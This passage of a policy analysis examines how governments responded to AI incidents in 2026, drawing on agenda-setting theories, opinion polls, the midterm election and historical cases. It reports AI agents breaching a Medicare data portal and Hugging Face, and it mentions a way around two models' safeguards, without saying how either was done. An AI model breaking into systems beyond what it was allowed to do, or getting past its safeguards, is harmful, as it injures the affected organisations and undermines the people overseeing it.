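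A company might guard its model weights well but disclose little about how it does so, so the low security score partly reflects a lack of disclosure. Some of the 16 companies, such as Adobe, also do not build the frontier models that worry governments most. Even so, a government that relies on a company's promise needs a way to check whether the company is keeping it, and the public record did not provide one for most of these companies.

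At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises to the British and South Korean governments, and a few others signed later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. That was progress, since only a few frameworks had existed before Seoul, but several signatories, including the French company Mistral, had not published one. Musk's xAI released a draft in time for the summit, missed its own three-month deadline for a final version, and published one in August.

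Companies also disagreed with critics about what the promises required. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and no regulator or court had the job of deciding who was right.

The promise to stop has rarely been tested in public. Anthropic's retreat from its commitments to pause suggests that such a promise is hard to keep while competitors continue. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, which shows that voluntary restraint can be substantial, but a government cannot count on it because the company decides when the restraint begins and ends.

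Companies have kept these promises best when compliance was cheap and visible, and they have disclosed least about expensive work that outsiders cannot observe. If the pattern holds, the six companies in the 2026 accord will probably announce their auditors by December 31, but the audits will vary greatly in what they examine. One advantage of the accord over the 2023 commitments is its standing task force, whose members can ask the companies for results. But the task force exists at the president's discretion, so the next president could dissolve it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

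## Whether accidents and public alarm produce larger measures

The case for waiting depends on governments doing more once the danger is clear. In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of real organizations, company leaders warned of worse to come, and large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted rules. Governments' responses to these events are some evidence of how they would respond to a bigger shock.

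### Two theories of sudden change

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, wanted to know why governments ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He described three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after an accident or a bad statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and argue over them, sometimes long before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in the national mood.

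A new law becomes likely when the three streams meet, at what Kingdon called a policy window. Usually a "policy entrepreneur", such as a senator or lobbyist, brings them together by presenting a proposal prepared earlier as the answer to whatever has just gone wrong. Windows close quickly because news coverage moves on, a sympathetic official leaves, or people take some action and feel they have dealt with the problem. Kingdon also thought that one disaster is seldom enough, and that a disaster matters most when it confirms an existing worry or is soon followed by another.

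For AI, this implies that an accident will help whichever measure already has a draft text and a sponsor, even if it is poorly suited to the accident. A modest step in the first weeks could also use up the chance to pass a larger one.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that change little for a long time and then change quickly. In their account, a small group of officials and companies controls policy on a subject, and a favorable public image of the subject keeps others from getting involved. When that image worsens, critics take the subject to courts, states and rival committees. Each newcomer attracts more, and policy can change a lot in a short time.

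Civilian nuclear power is one of their main cases. In the 1950s one congressional committee and the Atomic Energy Commission controlled policy on it, and the press wrote mostly about cheap electricity. Coverage turned negative from the late 1960s, and by 1977 Congress had abolished both bodies. The accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the industry's decline, happened two years later.

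In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner tested the idea on decades of federal budgets. If officials responded to problems in proportion to the evidence, yearly changes in spending should roughly follow a normal distribution. Instead, most changes were tiny and a few were enormous. Statisticians measure this shape by kurtosis,

K = E[(x − μ)^4] / σ^4,

where x is the percentage change in a spending category, μ is the average change and σ is the standard deviation. The fourth power gives rare extreme changes great weight. K equals 3 for a normal distribution, and it was far higher for the budgets. The pattern was stronger for laws and budgets than for news coverage and hearings, because more people have to agree to a budget than to a hearing. Pressure builds up behind the obstacles and then breaks through, sometimes as more change than the problem warrants.

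If this theory is right, attention to AI should jump well before the law does, and federal law should stay almost unchanged for a long time before it changes much. The theory is hard to refute because it gives no date for the large change, so a quiet year can be counted as equilibrium and a busy one as a punctuation. A steady series of measures, each a little stronger than the last, would count against it.

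### From Mythos to the December bills

The table sets the main events of 2026 beside what followed them.

| Event | What followed | Delay | Sign of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | May: plan to test models. June 2: voluntary testing order | About two months to the order | The order covers only hacking |
| June: officials hear of a way around the safeguards of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 12: export-control letter, withdrawn June 30 | Days | Press reports of a company's warning |
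| June: OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | November: Australia plans a crackdown | Five months, or two after the government learned of it | The prime minister condemned the breach |
| July: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | September 29: White House accord | About two months | The accord covers unintended break-ins |
| July: the same attack | November 16: California sues OpenAI | About four months | The suit concerns the attack |
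| September and October: OpenAI discloses more cases | October 15: White House task force starts on a warning system for breaches | Weeks | The system matches the failure |
| November 3: Democrats win Congress | Early December: three frontier bills, new or revised | One month | Democrats cite AI's rapid growth |

Executives acted within weeks, mostly through measures they could take alone. Congress enacted no frontier safety law in the eight months after Mythos.

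Congress seemed close to acting on AI safety in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Five days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on theirs. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that same day. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a bill for an AI kill switch, but none of the proposals had a timetable for a vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

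Governments can learn of an incident months after it happens. An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, *Information Age* reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The government was planning a crackdown about two months after learning of the breach, so the delay in learning of it was longer than the delay in responding. Similarly, most of the 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by October 16 dated from May or June, according to *Fortune*. The chance that governments will act in time therefore depends partly on whether companies notice incidents and report them promptly.

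California's suit against OpenAI is the response most clearly tied to an event. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. California could sue without passing a new law. But the suit concerns only OpenAI's past conduct, and its competitors would have to follow any resulting court orders only if a legislature or another court imposed the same requirements on them.

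The response to weaknesses in encryption may be the fastest one with lasting consequences. Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The US standards agency had published the first replacement standards in August 2024, after eight years of work, because it expected quantum computers to break the old ones eventually. A solution originally meant for a different problem was therefore ready before this one became urgent, almost exactly as Kingdon would predict.

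### Sequence and cause

A measure adopted after an incident might have been adopted anyway. It helps to ask whether the measure addresses the failure the incident revealed, whether someone had proposed it earlier, and what else happened at the time.

Mythos meets these tests well. The Trump administration reversed its hands-off policy within weeks, and its order covered only the danger that Mythos had made obvious. The European Commission negotiated specifically for access to Mythos. Other companies' models were also getting better at hacking, so the order might have come later in the year without Mythos, but Mythos very probably explains the timing.

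The cause of the September accord is less clear. It came two months after the Hugging Face attack but only about two weeks after a series of warnings by company leaders. On September 14 Trump was still calling the issue a "hoax". The next day Speaker Johnson said he and the president were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. The attack probably influenced the accord mainly through how people interpreted it. Amodei cited it as a reason for slowing down, his warning and others alarmed Congress, and the White House then had a reason to show it was doing something. An approaching election may also have helped.

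Officials used the alarm to adopt a policy they already liked, so the attack affected the accord's timing more than its content. Johnson had already said that the companies could police themselves, and Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Several of the bills are older than the incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal first introduced their testing bill in September 2025, and aides told Roll Call that Senator Thune's bill with Amy Klobuchar builds on one that got through committee in the previous Congress. The incidents seem to have strengthened proposals rather than created them. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, for instance, closely fits the Hugging Face attack. Pre-emption probably disappeared from the main bills more because of Democrats' growing power than because of the incidents, since a break-in at a software company has little bearing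 on whether California may regulate it.

Legislatures can also act without alarm. The European Union, California and New York all wrote their frontier AI laws before Mythos existed, in response to forecasts and general worry. Outside Europe, the resulting rules were weaker than those the December bills would impose. An accident may therefore affect how far a legislature goes more than whether it acts.

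Kingdon's account fits the evidence so far better than Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium. Attention to AI jumped, and critics took the subject to courts, states and local ballots, as the theory would predict. But federal policy moved in small steps, from a voluntary testing order to an accord with deadlines, except for the letter to Anthropic, which lasted 18 days. A large change in 2027 would support punctuated equilibrium, but almost anything that happened later would also be consistent with it.

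### What Americans said they wanted

Support for AI rules was very broad in the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives, may have chosen questions that suit them, but the results in its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) resemble the others.

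| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released September 30 | How important is it that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems? | 91% very or somewhat important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released September 30 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Labow, September 24–28 | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
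| Navigator Research, early October | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| Navigator Research, early October | Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? | 21% include AI, 61% inflation |

The questions are paraphrases, but the differences in wording matter. Hardly anyone opposes "guardrails", since the word doesn't specify a rule or a drawback. The question about independent standards is more informative because it mentions a drawback, and support barely drops. But it doesn't mention lost jobs, higher prices or China, which opponents of a real bill would bring up constantly.

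Quinnipiac also asked what AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent of respondents said companies should stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. That is far more support for the fourth rung of the ladder than Congress has shown. But 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Many people who want guardrails may be thinking of fraud or weapons rather than a model that escapes its developer's control.

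The salience of AI, meaning how much it matters to people compared with other issues, is much lower than support for regulating it. Sixty-six percent of Americans want more regulation, but only 21 percent put AI among their top five issues. Even if everyone in that 21 percent wants more regulation, another 45 percent of Americans want it without ranking AI that high. So at least two thirds of the people who favor stricter rules care more about five other issues, and a politician can ignore them fairly safely.

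This is changing fast, however. The share putting AI in their top five rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, a period that included the release of Mythos, and then to 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. The September warnings and the election campaign may have influenced the public more than Mythos did, although Mythos influenced the White House.

Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought that neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough. Voters had no obvious party to reward, since in the AP-NORC poll 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

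### The midterm election

Ballot measures related to AI were usually about data centers. Voters in November decided 41 local data center measures, most of them bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions, and opponents of data centers won all but two, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

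It is doubtful that the issue decided any of those larger races. In an October NBC News poll, only 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the country's most important issue. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted mainly for Republicans. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so attacking data centers no longer set a Democrat apart. That is plausible, but *CBS News exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the Republican defeat mainly to the economy.

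The local results show that many people will vote against AI companies when the question is concrete and affects where they live. But a county's ban on a data center doesn't change how companies test their models. If enough places banned data centers, a shortage of computing power might slow development somewhat, though companies could build elsewhere.

The election changes who chairs committees, calls witnesses and schedules votes from January 2027. Democrats plan a "flood" of bills on AI systems and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream has moved, and several bills are already drafted. The president can still veto them, and they still need Republican votes in the Senate. McQue's *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026) expects stiff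 opposition from the administration. Since 61 percent of Republicans in Navigator's poll wanted more regulation, some Republican senators might support a bill that the president dislikes, but few will lose a seat for refusing.

Attention could also go to issues other than model safety, such as chip smuggling. In the week the December bills appeared, both chambers were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chips smuggled to China. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) describes Democrats as having larger aims, but Hashim and colleagues expect many more Nvidia hearings and subpoenas in the new Congress. A smuggling scandal makes stricter export controls more likely, but it does much less to advance rules on testing, because smuggling is not evidence of whether a model is safe.

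### COVID-19

In March 2020, governments responded to COVID-19 with drastic measures that almost nobody would have called feasible that January. American health officials confirmed the country's first case on January 20. On March 6, President Trump signed an emergency spending law worth $8.3 billion. Three weeks later he signed another worth about $2.2 trillion, roughly 265 times as much, which the Senate had passed 96 to 0. By early April, the news agency AFP counted about half of the world's population as living under an order or official advice to stay at home.

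The response to Covid-19 was the kind of sudden policy change that Baumgartner and Jones call a punctuation, and it is the best reason to think that today's political limits on AI policy could vanish. But it came late. The virus had been spreading through American cities for weeks before governors closed anything, partly because faulty test kits kept officials from detecting it. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated in 2020 that taking the same measures a week earlier would have prevented about half of the deaths reported by early May.

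A week mattered because infections grew exponentially. If cases double every three days, a delay of seven days multiplies them by

2^(7/3) ≈ 5.

METR's time horizon for AI doubles about every 3.6 months, so the same number of doublings takes (7/3) × 3.6 = 8.4 months, about as long as the time from Mythos to the December bills. This compares only speed, since a model with five times the time horizon is not five times as harmful. But it suggests that an eight-month delay, which is not unusual for a legislature, could be about as damaging in AI as a week's delay was in March 2020.

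AI lacks several features that made the COVID-19 response possible. Officials could count COVID-19 deaths every day, whereas the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. Governors already had broad public health powers, and the public understood the crude remedy of keeping people apart. The virus also had no commercial value, whereas a government that wanted to stop AI development would have to act against some of its most valuable companies and against products that more than a billion people use.

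The emergency also did not lead to lasting preparation on the same scale. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a plan of about $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never funded most of it, and the opportunity to pass such a large measure was gone before the pandemic ended.

### The Y2K bug

With the Y2K bug, by contrast, governments and companies spent heavily before anything went wrong. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned of this since the 1970s, but most of the work took place in the last few years before the deadline. In early 1997 the White House budget office estimated that federal repairs would cost $2.3 billion, but they ended up costing about $8.5 billion. The Commerce Department put the cost to the whole country at roughly $100 billion, or around 1 percent of a year's output.

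When the date came, little failed. Some people concluded that the money had been wasted, pointing to countries such as Italy that had done much less and also had few problems. Others replied that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that American companies had already repaired. The dispute has never quite ended, as is common when prevention succeeds.

Early action on the Y2K bug was possible because the problem was so specific. Everyone knew the date, and an engineer could test a system by setting its clock forward. The fix was tedious but well understood. Nobody stood to gain from the bug, and a bank that didn't fix it would suffer the consequences itself.

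General predictions of transformative AI have little in common with Y2K. Serious forecasts range from 2027 to after 2050, researchers disagree about how to align a very capable system, and a company that takes risks can impose much of the damage on others. But parts of the AI problem do resemble Y2K. The switch to new encryption has known standards and a list of systems to replace, and the government had planned since 2022 to finish most of it by 2035. Repairing insecure software at hospitals and power companies is similar. Governments might well pay for this kind of work in advance. Loss of control over AI is closer to COVID-19, except that there is no crude remedy that governments have clear legal authority to use.

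### What passes in a hurry

When public alarm prompts a government to act, it may act badly. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and only one senator voted against it. The NSA later relied on one of its sections to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a court ruled that the law did not authorize this. As a safeguard, Congress had set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date gives legislators a chance to reconsider a measure, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

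The export-control letter of June 2026 was hasty in a similar way. An American criminal could have exploited the flaw in the two models' safeguards as easily as a foreign one, but the letter restricted only foreigners, because export law was the tool officials had.

Haste can also produce a good law. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Most of the United States had escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug, using a power that Congress had granted after a poisoning in 1937. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and his bill had stalled. It became law in October, less than three months after the news broke, without its main provisions on prices. The law required companies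 to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, although the alarm over thalidomide had been about safety.

Kefauver's law is a good model for what AI safety advocates hope will happen, and it shows how much depends on work done before a disaster. The drug agency already had a reviewer who understood the evidence and could reject a drug, and the senator already had a bill. As of December 2026, draft AI bills exist, but the American agency that would test most models for dangers other than hacking still has no statutory power to reject one.
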